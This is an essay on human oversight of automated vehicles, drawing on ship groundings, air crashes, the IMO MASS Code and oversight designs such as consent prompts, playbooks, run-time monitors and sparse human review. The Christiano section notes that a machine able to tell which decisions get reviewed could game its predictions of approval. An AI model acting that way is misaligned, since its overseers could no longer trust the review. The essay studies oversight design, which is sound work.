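The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. Its autopilot was in a mode that followed a programmed track over the ground and corrected for wind and current, which is what the officer steering 090 would have wanted. For this it needed the ship's position, which came from a GPS receiver. The cable to the receiver's antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

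The receiver's designers had planned for a lost satellite signal. When the signal was lost, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the compass and the ship's measured speed. It kept sending positions to the autopilot, which treated them as satellite positions and stopped correcting for wind and current.

The industry's data standard had no agreed way for a receiver of this kind to report that it had switched to dead reckoning. Raytheon's receiver kept labelling its data as GPS but marked it invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks, stop transmitting or repeat the same position, so it had not programmed the autopilot to read the invalid mark. Both companies' readings of the standard were defensible, but together they left the crew without a warning at the main console.

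The autopilot did have an alarm for bad positions. It calculated its own dead-reckoned position and sounded if

|receiver's position − autopilot's estimate| > 200 m

While the satellite signal was available, this check compared the ship's measured position with an estimate. After the cable came loose, it compared two estimates made from the same compass and speed data, so the difference stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted.

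The crew had learned from experience to rely on this alarm. On earlier voyages, a poor satellite signal had made the reported position jump about, which usually set the alarm off. However, the alarm did not go off when the signal was lost completely.

Wind and sea from the east-north-east pushed the ship 17 miles off its track in about 33 hours, or half a knot on average. At the ship's average speed of nearly 19 knots, this drift changed its direction of travel by only about a degree and a half. The crew had several ways to discover the error.

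| Evidence | What happened |
|---|---|
| "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS receiver's small screen, meaning no satellite position and dead reckoning | Officers read the coordinates from the same screen and missed the letters |
| Loran-C, a separate system using radio stations on land | Officers treated it as a backup and did not deliberately compare the two |
| The buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer took another buoy for it on the radar and could not check by eye because of the sun's glare |
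| The next buoy in the lanes | The second officer never saw it but told the master otherwise |
| The depth alarm | Someone had left it at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3 |
| The radar | The second officer had it on a 6-mile range, and a 12-mile range would have shown Nantucket |
| Lookouts' reports of red lights, then of blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged them and did nothing |

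The depth alarm might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning. The receiver had also sounded a series of chirps when it lost the satellites, but they lasted one second and came from the chart room behind the console. The installer had not used the receiver's connection for a louder external alarm.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required, but each position was a dead-reckoning estimate from the same receiver that fed the electronic map, so the two agreed. The chief officer testified to comparing GPS with Loran-C at 5 and 6 pm on the second day and finding a difference of about a mile. That is hard to reconcile with the ship's actual error, which would already have been about 14 miles if the ship had drifted steadily.

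At 10.25 pm on 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training, deficient design and the second officer's inaction as the probable cause. This seems fairer than blaming either the crew or the equipment alone. The officers ignored evidence that they would have checked had they followed ordinary seamanship. But the loose cable was an unremarkable fault, and the designers had given the autopilot no independent way to detect its effect. The NTSB recommended systems that compare several position receivers and alert the crew when their readings differ.

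STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision as the next stage of development. The Royal Majesty's position alarm was already a form of automated supervision, but it relied on the same data as the system it supervised.

### Ovit, 2013

The Royal Majesty's planned track was safe, but the position it was using was wrong. The chemical tanker Ovit's position was correct, and the error was in its planned track, which ran over a sandbank.

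The ship Ovit navigated by an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), which shows a ship's position and planned route on a digital chart. ECDIS can also check a route for hazards and sound an alarm when the ship approaches shallow water. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) examined the system after Ovit ran aground in the Dover Strait on 18 September 2013. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014) found that an inexperienced junior officer had planned the route without supervision. The master did not check it before departure, and the chief officer did not check it when taking over the watch at 2.30 am.

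The chief officer set the chart to a scale close to that of the radar's 12-mile display and monitored the ship's position only against the planned line, so everything seemed to be going well. The cadet on lookout saw flashing white lights ahead but did not identify or report them. At 4.34 am, the ship ran aground on the Varne Bank.

The system's settings were also instructions, and several people had left them in a poor state. The Nautical Institute's *201505 ECDIS unassisted grounding* (2015) notes that the safety contour, the depth line that the system treats as the edge of safe water, was still at its factory default. The audible alarm was broken, but repairing it would not have moved the planned route off the sandbank.

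After the grounding, the chief officer needed 19 minutes to realise what had happened. An engine alarm had sounded at 4.37, so the lack of movement looked like a propulsion problem. The second engineer reported that one of the ship's two propulsion units was available, and the chief officer ordered power ahead. When the ship still did not move, that seemed to confirm the engine trouble. The chief officer saw the shallow water only after zooming in on the chart, because it had not been apparent in the less detailed view.

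The officers had taken a course ashore on this system, but their training did not prevent any of this. MAIB's chief inspector observed that equipment could meet the regulations and still let a crew run it with key safety features disabled or circumvented. At the time, more than 30 manufacturers made these systems, each with its own controls.

Poor routes can also arise during a voyage. MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Muros* (2017) describes how the ship ran onto Haisborough Sand, off Norfolk, in 2016 while following a plan that the officer of the watch had recently revised on the chart system. It stayed there for six days. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Douwent* (2014) reports that another ship grounded on the same sand in 2013 after the waypoint selected in its GPS receiver was out of sequence. On both ships, a late change to the instructions replaced a plan that others might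 have had time to check.

### HMNZS Manawanui, 2024

Ovit's chief officer blamed the engines after the ship had grounded. A similar misdiagnosis on the New Zealand navy ship Manawanui came before the grounding and helped cause the loss of the ship.

On 5 October 2024 Manawanui was surveying uncharted water close to a reef off Samoa, with 75 people on board. It moved and steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push the ship in any direction. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry HMNZS Manawanui* reconstructed the approach to the reef from the ship's voyage recorder:

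- At 18:13:08 the crew put the ship into autopilot on a heading of 340°, towards the reef.
- At 18:14:47 the officer in charge of the ship used the thruster controls to order a turn to starboard, but the ship held its heading.
- At 18:15:53 the officer ordered a sharper turn and raised the power from about 50% to 75%.
- At 18:16:43 the officer ordered both thrusters astern, reaching full power 17 seconds later. They continued to push the ship ahead.
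- At 18:17:59 the ship struck the reef at about 10.7 knots, having been doing about 6 knots before the attempted turn.
- At about 18:27:40 the crew disengaged the autopilot and the thrusters responded.

The autopilot held its set heading despite the officer's steering orders, but the extra power evidently took effect, so the attempts to turn and stop made the ship hit the reef faster. The Asiana crew had faced a similar problem when they took over some of their aircraft's controls and left others in an automatic mode.

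The crew did not realise that the ship was in autopilot and concluded that the thruster controls had failed, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). A thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand, and less than half a minute after engaging the autopilot, the two officers on the bridge were discussing machinery breakdown drills. The defect or the discussion may have made the crew more likely to suspect a breakdown, though the Court did not name either as a reason for the error.

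Following the correct procedure for a thruster failure would have saved the ship even though the diagnosis was wrong, because the first step was to take the ship out of autopilot. The crew had just over three minutes between the first failed turn and the reef. A short checklist whose first steps help under several diagnoses is therefore more useful than one that works only if the crew understands the problem.

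The Court could later tell from the thrusters' movements which mode the ship had been in. In autopilot, one thruster pointed straight along the ship while the other steered. Someone on the bridge could in principle have noticed this pattern, but only if they knew the system well. The officer in charge of the ship had the navy's endorsement for it, but the captain and the officer supervising the survey did not.

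The crew abandoned ship that evening and everyone survived. Manawanui caught fire, capsized and sank. The Court found no evidence of a power, steering or control failure. It concluded that the direct cause was a series of human errors and listed many contributing factors, including poor survey planning, inadequate risk management and missing procedures.

### Turning seamanship into numbers

The hazards in these accidents stayed in one place, but other ships move, and their officers are also interpreting rules. The COLREGs specify which of two ships should give way in most encounters but leave much of the rest to the people on the bridge. Under Rule 8, action to avoid a collision must be positive and taken in "ample time", with due regard to "good seamanship". Rule 2 requires mariners to consider special circumstances that may make them depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

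Collision-avoidance software generally begins with two quantities that ships' radars have long calculated, the distance between two ships at their closest point and the time until they reach it. If r is the position of the other ship relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, then

time to closest point: t = −(r · v) / (v · v)

distance at closest point: d = |r + vt|

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another is 6 miles ahead and 6 miles to the right, heading west at 12 knots. Here r is (6, 6) and v is (−12, −12), so t is 144/288 and d is zero, which means the ships will collide in half an hour unless one acts. Rule 15 requires the northbound ship to give way, because the other is on its starboard side, and Rule 17 requires the westbound ship to keep its course and speed.

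The northbound ship can turn to starboard and pass behind the other. The latest time it can turn depends on the size of the turn and how much room the programmer wants. The table gives this time in minutes before the collision would have happened, assuming that the ship turns instantly and keeps its speed.

| Room wanted at the closest point | 10° turn | 30° turn | 60° turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 miles | 20 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
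| 1 mile | 41 | 13.7 | 7.1 |
| 2 miles | 81 | 27.3 | 14.1 |

The COLREGs do not specify a safe passing distance, so the programmer has to choose one. Half a mile might be generous in a crowded strait but reckless on the open ocean, and a loaded tanker needs more room than a ferry. The programmer must also decide how long before the last possible moment a ship has to act for its action to count as being in "ample time".

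A 10° turn made early enough gives the same passing distance as a 60° turn made late, so software that tests only the closest distance would accept either. Under Rule 8, an alteration should also be large enough for another ship to notice readily. The officer of the westbound ship may not notice a 10° turn on a radar screen, and may conclude that nobody is giving way. Rule 17 then allows that officer to act too. If the northbound ship's program is set to make a 60° turn seven minutes before the collision, and the other officer decides at twelve minutes not to wait any longer, both ships may manoeuvre at the same time. The program would have met its definition of ample time, but its assumption that the other ship would hold its course would have been wrong.

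The boundaries between types of encounter are also imprecise. Ships meeting on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal" courses must both turn to starboard, while in a crossing only one gives way. Suppose one program treats courses as nearly reciprocal if they are within 6° of exactly opposite, and another uses 10°. In an encounter at 8°, the second program would plan for both ships to turn, while the first might plan to hold course. Under the COLREGs, an officer who is unsure whether an encounter is head-on, or whether a risk of collision exists, must assume that it is or does. A program that classifies every encounter by a fixed threshold has no way to represent doubt, so it never applies these provisions unless its designer adds a measure of uncertainty and decides how much of it counts as doubt.

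With three ships, the rules can conflict. A ship may have to hold its course for one vessel on its port side while giving way to another on its starboard side. An officer would probably slow down or turn before the conflict became acute, and call it good seamanship. A programmer can have the system search for a manoeuvre that keeps clear of both ships, and can rank the rules by priority, as rulebooks do for cars. The departure clause in Rule 2 could then become a condition for dropping the lower-priority rules, for example when no permitted turn leaves half a mile of room.

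Such a condition covers the danger it measures, but the clause also covers special circumstances that its drafters did not list. A fishing boat may have its nets out, or an uncharted shoal may prevent a ship from turning. If testers score the software against its own distances and times, a good result shows that it calculates correctly. To find out whether it also shows good seamanship, they need experienced mariners to judge the encounters, including ones the programmers did not choose.

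### Watching ships from the shore

One answer to these gaps is to keep a mariner in charge, but from a centre ashore that may look after several ships. Ovit's grounding is a small example of what can go wrong, because someone ashore was watching that ship too.

The coastguard at Dover monitored the strait by radar and had an alarm for ships approaching the Varne Bank. The alarm sounded at 4.11 am, 23 minutes before Ovit grounded. The operator silenced it through a menu that "authorised" the approach, then went back to a radio conversation with another ship. MAIB found that the operator was unqualified and unsupervised, and that nobody had formalised the procedure for warning ships.

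At 4.49 the operator called Ovit, said that the ship might be on the bank and asked whether everything was all right. The chief officer replied that the engine had broken down and would be working in about five minutes. The operator asked how much water was under the ship, and the chief officer said about 10 metres. The chief officer promised to call back after the repairs, and the operator accepted this. The operator did not ask outright whether the ship was aground until 5.07.

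So the person ashore had better evidence but let a confident report from the ship override it. Unlike a coastguard operator, a remote operator could have steered Ovit and would have had data from its instruments instead of radio reports. But a remote operator could still silence an alarm while busy with another ship, or accept a wrong diagnosis.

Ramidi (2026), in *The MASS Code*, argues that companies should staff remote centres for the worst credible demand, because bad weather or heavy traffic can affect several ships together. Suppose, using invented figures, that one operator has six ships and each needs full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will need it at once about 3% of the time, or 47 minutes a day. If a storm raises each ship's need to 30% of the time, two or more will need attention at once 58% of the time. If the operator had only two ships,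 both would need attention at once 9% of the time in the same storm. Waymo's remote assistants met the same problem in the San Francisco blackout.

Handing over control is another weak point. When the watch changed on the Royal Majesty at 8 pm, the chief officer did not mention that nobody had seen the entrance buoy by eye, and the second officer accepted a doubtful identification as fact. These officers were on the same bridge, and a remote operator who takes over from a computer, or from a colleague leaving a shift, may have less information. Ramidi wants training to concentrate on difficult handovers, with conflicting or missing data, and wants assessors to judge when operators intervene and how well the ship recovers. Ramidi argues from experience in other industries and offers no measurements from ships.

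### The MASS Code

In May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the voluntary *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable.

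The Code covers a ship only if its technology adds to or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform, by running them autonomously or remotely, so better automation alone is not enough. The Code would not have applied to the Royal Majesty, a passenger ship, or to Manawanui, a naval one, and Ovit's ordinary autopilot and chart system would probably not have qualified either. Crews on conventional ships will keep facing the problems seen in these accidents, whatever happens to autonomous ships.

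For ships it does cover, the Code calls for a clearly defined operational envelope, which describes the whole ship's capabilities and limits. The envelope includes the area of operation, traffic, weather, communications and the division of tasks between people and machines. Each autonomous or remote system also has its own operational design domain (ODD) and should be able to detect whether it is operating within that domain. If one system leaves its domain, the ship may continue in a "degraded state", provided the ship as a whole remains within its envelope. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined, assessed and tested in advance.

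This would be a sensible way to treat a lost satellite signal. An autopilot that detected the loss could alert the crew, use another source of position or slow the ship down. But the Royal Majesty's position alarm was also meant to detect bad data. How reliably a system can detect a departure from the ODD depends on how independent its evidence is.

Fallback states have a similar limit. The Code describes them as a response to failures or conditions identified at the design stage, which leaves out whatever the designers did not think of. Under the Code, risk assessors should also consider systemic hazards, including unforeseen interactions between parts that each work properly, which partly makes up for this. The Raytheon receiver and the STN Atlas autopilot fit that description well, but an assessor would still have had to notice that the two companies understood "GPS" differently.

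Remote centres need a separate certificate for each ship they operate, based on surveys that test the centre, the ship and the connection between them. Each ship also needs its own document setting the minimum staff at the centre. A centre with several ships needs an overall plan for watchkeeping, which every government that issued one of those documents must approve. The Code does not fix a number of ships per operator, but it gives the example of a centre approved for one ship, where adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval. That is the right time to ask Ramidi's question about the worst day.

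The Code makes human oversight and control one of its objectives, and defines override as taking over functions that are running autonomously or remotely. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board, as IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) explains. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, writes that the master must be genuinely able to intervene, not just be named in a document.

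The officers of Manawanui had that ability, since they could have disengaged the autopilot at any moment, but they did not know that they needed to. A master ashore will depend even more on displays that prominently show the current mode and the source of every position. Ramidi adds that companies should decide in advance who may change the voyage plan, who may override the automation and who may let a ship continue in a degraded state. Otherwise the master could be responsible for a decision that someone else had the practical power to make.

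The voluntary period is meant to test the Code before it becomes binding. IMO planned to re-establish a working group at the committee's December 2026 session to develop a framework for an experience-building phase, in which governments submit data on how the Code works in practice. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* (2026), IMO intends to develop the mandatory version in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032.

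Much depends on what the participants report. Ramidi suggests near misses, how often operators intervene, communications failures and false alarms. If participants reported only groundings, six years would yield too few cases to learn from, and the reports would leave out ships that drifted for a day without hitting anything.

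## Which designs of oversight help?

The MASS Code calls for human oversight and a means of override, but designers still have to decide what the person in charge can see and control. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, complain of machines that do not show what they are doing, why, or when they will finish, or that do not respond to human direction when something goes wrong. The corresponding design aims are observability and directability.

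Effective oversight does not require the machine to do less. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish what a machine can do unaided from what people allow it to do unaided. Allowing too much is over-trust, while allowing too little wastes the machine's ability, as when NASA had a sizeable team of engineers micromanage its early Mars rovers because a mistake would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues also object to giving a whole vehicle a single level of autonomy, since it performs several functions at once and each may need a different arrangement. For example, a ship might maintain its own speed, propose course changes, and leave the choice of anchorage to its master.

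### Showing what the machine is about to do

Cockpit displays generally show what the automation is doing more clearly than why it is doing it. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that this matters because designers set some of the automation's goals, such as a minimum airspeed, and pilots may not have these in mind. A better display would show the current goal, the resulting path and the next mode change.

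A display of the predicted path lets a supervisor see where a numerical value, such as a rate of descent, will lead. At 145 knots, the Air Inter flight's rate of descent near Strasbourg meant a slope of about 12.7°, nearly four times as steep as intended. A side view that included the terrain would have shown the path running into the mountain.

Showing the next mode helps with mode changes that fail to happen. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed off its route. Barshi thinks the likely cause was partly that the crew did not recognise that their Boeing 747 had stayed in heading mode instead of switching to navigation mode. Olson mentions another possibility, a mistake in entering the route. A map showing both the planned route and the predicted path could have exposed the mode error, but if the planned route was wrong, the two lines would have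 matched. The Royal Majesty's display had a similar weakness, because it plotted a normal-looking track from a false position.

It can also be hard for operators to see how close automation is to its limits. After an engine failure on a China Airlines 747 off San Francisco, the autopilot applied more and more control force to keep the wings level as the aircraft slowed. The pilots could not easily see this, and the force they needed when they disengaged the autopilot surprised them. The aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, recommend that a machine continuously show how much effort it needs to stay on target, and why that effort is growing, instead of sounding an alarm when it can no longer do so.

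Giving supervisors more information does not always help. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with evidence of an error still missed it because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. In some experiments, explaining a machine's reasoning made people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, but the combined results of ten experiments did not show a reliable improvement in performance. Pilots who received fuller explanations of a flight planner's suggestions looked at fewer alternatives. Explanations can make people check less, which helps only if the suggestion is good.

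### Correcting part of the plan

Many controls offer a poor choice between leaving the machine alone and taking over completely. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes an aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots pushed the nose down with the elevators while the autopilot trimmed it up with the stabiliser. On that model at the time, pushing on the controls did not override the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The pilots needed to disconnect the autopilot or change its goal, but did neither because they did not know what the goal was.

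*Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) reports an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, in which conflict with the machine led operators to persist with what they were already doing and narrowed their attention. A supervisor in that state is unlikely to search a menu for the right mode.

Reprogramming an automated system is the usual alternative to taking over from it, and is often harder. Olson cites a study of pilots of highly automated aircraft in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding the automation involved reprogramming it rather than flying by hand. This suggests that the most useful improvement would be a quick way to change one part of a plan without changing the rest.

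Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed doing this with a "playbook", named after a sports team's set of rehearsed moves. The supervisor and the machine share a list of named plays, each made up of smaller tasks. The supervisor can call a play and leave the details to the machine, or specify some of them. A remote operator might order a ship to "wait outside the harbour" and add that it must stay north of a cable and be ready to enter by six. Planning software works out the rest, including the course, within those limits and reports if no plan satisfies them all.

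Playbooks take work to write and learn, and they shorten instructions without making them complete. "Wait outside the harbour" rests on assumptions about depth, traffic and weather, and an operator who has forgotten them may get an unwelcome result. Help may also be needed in a situation for which nobody wrote a play.

Sometimes a prohibition is the easiest correction. Dekker and Woods found that air traffic controllers, in one situation, preferred to tell aircraft where not to go, which was enough and took less work than directing each one. Remote assistants do something similar when they mark a lane as closed and let a driverless car find its own way round. A prohibition requires less knowledge of the machine than a complete new plan, and it is still useful if the machine later has to change its route for another reason.

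### Waiting for approval or proceeding without it

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under management by exception, it proceeds unless a person stops it. If the supervisor is too busy, asleep or confused to respond, the first machine keeps waiting and the second proceeds, so the choice between them should depend partly on whether waiting or proceeding is less dangerous. A ship on a collision course can't wait long for approval to turn, but an empty taxi behind a school bus can wait safely.

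Consent protects people only if they understand what they are approving. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots in a simulator. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and each descent contained a different conflict. The pilots often missed the conflict and so did not reject or correct what the automation proposed. They did worse under time pressure.

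The type of conflict made a large difference to how well pilots detected it. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish conflicts over goals from conflicts over implementation. An instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft creates a goal conflict, because the goal is impossible. An implementation conflict arises when the goal is reasonable but the automation does more or less than the pilot expected, or pursues the goal in an unwanted way. In the 2001 study, pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected.

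A consent screen could help by listing an action's side effects along with its purpose. On some aircraft, for example, entering a new runway makes the flight management computer delete the altitude limits stored for the approach. That makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but if the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller expects the pilot to keep to those limits. A pilot who sees that the new runway has appeared has no reason to look for deleted limits. The screen could show "runway changed, three altitude limits deleted".

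Automatic loading of instructions can weaken consent further. Olson describes a system that loaded controllers' digital messages directly into the flight computer. This saved the pilots typing but left them less aware of the aircraft's current state and less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed, some were slow to intervene or tried to diagnose a fault in the autopilot, which was working correctly.

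Greater distrust of the machine did not solve the problem either. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots were worse at detecting conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, but also when they had low trust in the automation. Distrust does not give pilots the clear idea they need of what the machine should do next.

Leaving the final decision to a person can still keep them alert, even if it does not guarantee that the decision is well informed. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared manual, partly automated and fully automated versions of a military flying task. In the partly automated version, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release a weapon. Pilots responded faster in a separate monitoring task with the partly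 automated version than with the fully automated one. Both automated versions produced less tracking error than manual control.

### The trouble with stepping in only for exceptions

Management by exception saves supervisors attention by letting them ignore everything that goes well. It was recommended to factory managers long before computers, and planners later proposed it for air traffic control. Under this proposal, pilots would choose their own routes and keep their aircraft apart, and controllers would intervene only when something went wrong.

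Dekker and Woods gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of this future system and then a series of incidents to resolve together. In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio near two crossing streams of traffic. Its altitude reporting had also failed, just after it reported starting a climb, so nobody knew how high it was or where it would land.

One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft at once. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would waste airspace. Letting the aircraft keep their freedom but requiring them to announce each manoeuvre in advance would have swamped the controllers with messages. Taking over only the leading aircraft would have mixed two kinds of control in the same airspace, which could make matters worse. A general warning would have been hard to word because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. In the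 end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

The participants had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to include and how much to restrict each one, and these choices depended on one another. If they intervened early, the intervention had to be broad because they did not yet know which aircraft were at risk. If they waited, it could be narrower, but it had to be detailed and they had little time to prepare it. Dekker and Woods concluded that experience would not remove this dilemma.

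If an alarm decides when a supervisor should step in, whoever sets its threshold still has to choose between false alarms and late warnings. Suppose two aircraft are closing at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. If a controller needs a minute to understand the conflict, another to give instructions, and a third for the turn to take effect, the alarm has to sound when the aircraft are 45 miles apart. Many conflicts flagged at that distance would resolve without the controller. An alarm set at 15 miles would be right more often, but it would usually sound too late, because only one minute would be left.

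Controllers also have difficulty learning when to intervene, because if they intervene early and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the intervention was necessary. Dekker and Woods expected controllers to drift towards intervening later until a near miss frightened them into acting earlier again. These were small studies of an imagined system, and they did not measure accident rates. However, the experienced people who took part disagreed about how to respond to a problem even though they had been told to expect trouble.

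### Asking a question instead of guessing

A machine that can detect an ambiguous command can also ask what the person meant. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 descending towards Cali, Colombia, intended to fly to the Rozo radio beacon. They entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a different beacon, near Bogotá. The aircraft began turning almost completely around, among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise it, and the aircraft then hit a mountain.

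A human navigator would probably have questioned the order, because it made no sense for a flight about to land at Cali. The computer matched the letter exactly but had no way to recognize that the result was odd. Software could catch this kind of mistake by comparing a command with the rest of the flight plan. For instance, it could ask the pilots to confirm any new point that would turn a descending aircraft more than 90° away from its destination.

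When the runway changes, the computer deletes the altitude limits, which is also a guess about what the pilot wants. Its designers made that choice in advance for every flight, but they could have had the computer prompt the pilot to keep or delete the limits.

Questions take time, so a designer needs some rule for when they are worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the machine's preferred reading is correct, C the cost of acting on a wrong reading and b the cost of asking. If the person always answers correctly, the machine should ask when

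(1 − p) × C > b

Suppose a passenger tells a driverless taxi to "stop by the church" and there are two churches on the route. The software assigns a 90% probability to one of them. A wrong stop would mean a ten-minute walk for the passenger, and a question would take ten seconds. The expected loss from guessing is 0.1 × 600 = 60 seconds, so the taxi should ask. At 99%, the expected loss is six seconds, so it should guess. In the Cali case, where an error meant the loss of the aircraft, even a very small doubt would have justified a question.

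People also answer less carefully when most questions are needless, so a machine that asks too often can make its important questions useless. If the passenger has learned to press "yes" without reading, and corrects only one mistake in ten, the benefit of asking falls from 60 seconds to six and no longer justifies the interruption. The formula also depends on p, so a program that is wrongly certain will never ask. Better understanding of language would help in the church example, but at Cali the clue was in the aircraft's situation, not the letter.

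*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) describes two measures researchers have used for this burden. Bother cost is how often, or for how long, a machine asks for help. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a request before performance falls below an acceptable level. A question is safest when neglect time is long. Waymo's confirmation requests in the San Francisco blackout had a short neglect time, since a waiting car soon blocked a junction. The question about the Austin school bus showed that a badly worded request can turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

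### Consulting people on a small share of decisions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a way for a machine to use human judgement without waiting for it. Whenever the machine would benefit from a person's opinion, it consults someone at random, with a very small probability such as 0.001%. Whether or not it does, it predicts what the person would say and acts on that prediction. The occasional real answers are used to train and test its predictions. These answers can arrive long after the decision, so the person can spend an hour on a choice that the machine had to make in a tenth of a second.

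A fleet that made a million such decisions a day would consult people about ten times. This would take little of people's time, but it would rarely catch mistakes. If the fleet made the same mistake 12 times, as in Waymo's list of school-bus citations, the chance that a person would see any of them is about 0.012%, or one in 8,000. The protection therefore has to come from the system's predictions of what people would say. A system that had learned what people think of passing stopped school buses could predict their objection and wait, even if nobody was watching.

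The proposal can therefore fail if the prediction is wrong, or if it correctly predicts a mistake that the person would have made. It also works only if the machine can't tell in advance which decisions a person will review, since otherwise it could learn to predict approval for those and make useless predictions about the rest. Predictions are likely to be weakest in unfamiliar situations, where instructions also tend to fail. A company could consult people more often in those situations if the software recognised them as unfamiliar.

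### Handing over to something simpler

All the designs so far need a person, or a good prediction of what a person would do. A run-time monitor instead checks the machine while it operates and switches control to a simpler backup if the machine is about to break a safety condition. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switching mechanism, so the main controller can be as complicated as its makers like, even a neural network that nobody can fully verify.

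The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s and its backup can only brake in a straight line. If switching takes 0.3 seconds and the brakes slow the car at 6 m/s², it needs

14 × 0.3 + 14²/(2 × 6) = 20.5 m

The monitor does not need to intervene until the clear road ahead shrinks to 20.5 m. But if a wet road limited braking to 3 m/s², the car would still be travelling at about 36 km/h when it reached the obstacle. The proof that the backup works depends on the assumed grip, which is part of K, like any other assumption about the world. Engineers can assume the worst grip, but the monitor will then interrupt more often when nothing is wrong. Uber's fear of such interruptions led to its one-second delay in Tempe.

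In aviation, the pilot has usually been the backup. Alves and colleagues note that the safety case for automated aircraft functions currently relies on transferring authority to a human when something goes wrong. Regulators approved MCAS on the assumption that pilots would take over if it failed. Alves and colleagues argue that automation will have to take on some of this backup role if aircraft fly with smaller crews.

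When no backup can continue the task, the vehicle needs a safe state to wait in. Zilberstein calls a state "live" if the system can still reach its goal, perhaps with human help, and a "dead end" if it can't. When the Mars rover Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode in which it keeps its battery charged and stays in contact with Earth while it waits for engineers to make a new plan. A rover that can't recharge its flat battery has reached a dead end.

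Waiting works well on Mars because nothing else is using the road. Elsewhere, stopping can be the most dangerous choice:

- An aircraft in flight can't stop at all.
- A ship that stops its engines in a 2-knot current, half a mile from a shoal, reaches the shoal in 15 minutes.
- A driver doing 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 117 m to stop. If fog limits the view to 80 m, that driver hits a car stationary in the lane at about 50 mph.

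Always moving out of the way is no safer, as Cruise's pull-over showed. A designer therefore needs several fallbacks and a way to choose among them, which depends on recognising the situation. The designer must also consider the people affected outside the vehicle. Nearly all the Waymo cars that stalled in the blackout were in live states by Zilberstein's definition, since they later drove on, but one of them had delayed an ambulance.

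Zilberstein suggests that planning software should first keep the system in a live state and then look for the most efficient way to its goal. The software might not have time to plan a whole journey in detail, but it could still make sure that each step leaves the system a safe way to wait. He also suggests that the system override human actions that lead to dead ends. This would help when a remote assistant slips, but it would be disastrous if the system had misjudged the situation and the person was right, as at Nagoya, so people need a way to cancel the override.

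### How much automation to supervise

Designers also have to choose how much to automate. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Linda Onnasch in 2014, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Her team ranked versions of each system by their degree of automation, which rises as the machine does more to gather and analyse information and to choose and carry out actions. More automation improved performance while the automation worked but made recovery worse when it broke down. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

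Kendall's tau is +1 if every increase in automation improves performance and −1 if every increase worsens it. Across the experiments, it averaged +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for recovery. Leaving ties aside, −0.34 means that the more automated of two versions gave the worse recovery about two times in three. The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action, with averages of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery, although few of the six experiments in that group measured recovery. This suggests leaving people some part in choosing the action if their ability to take over matters.

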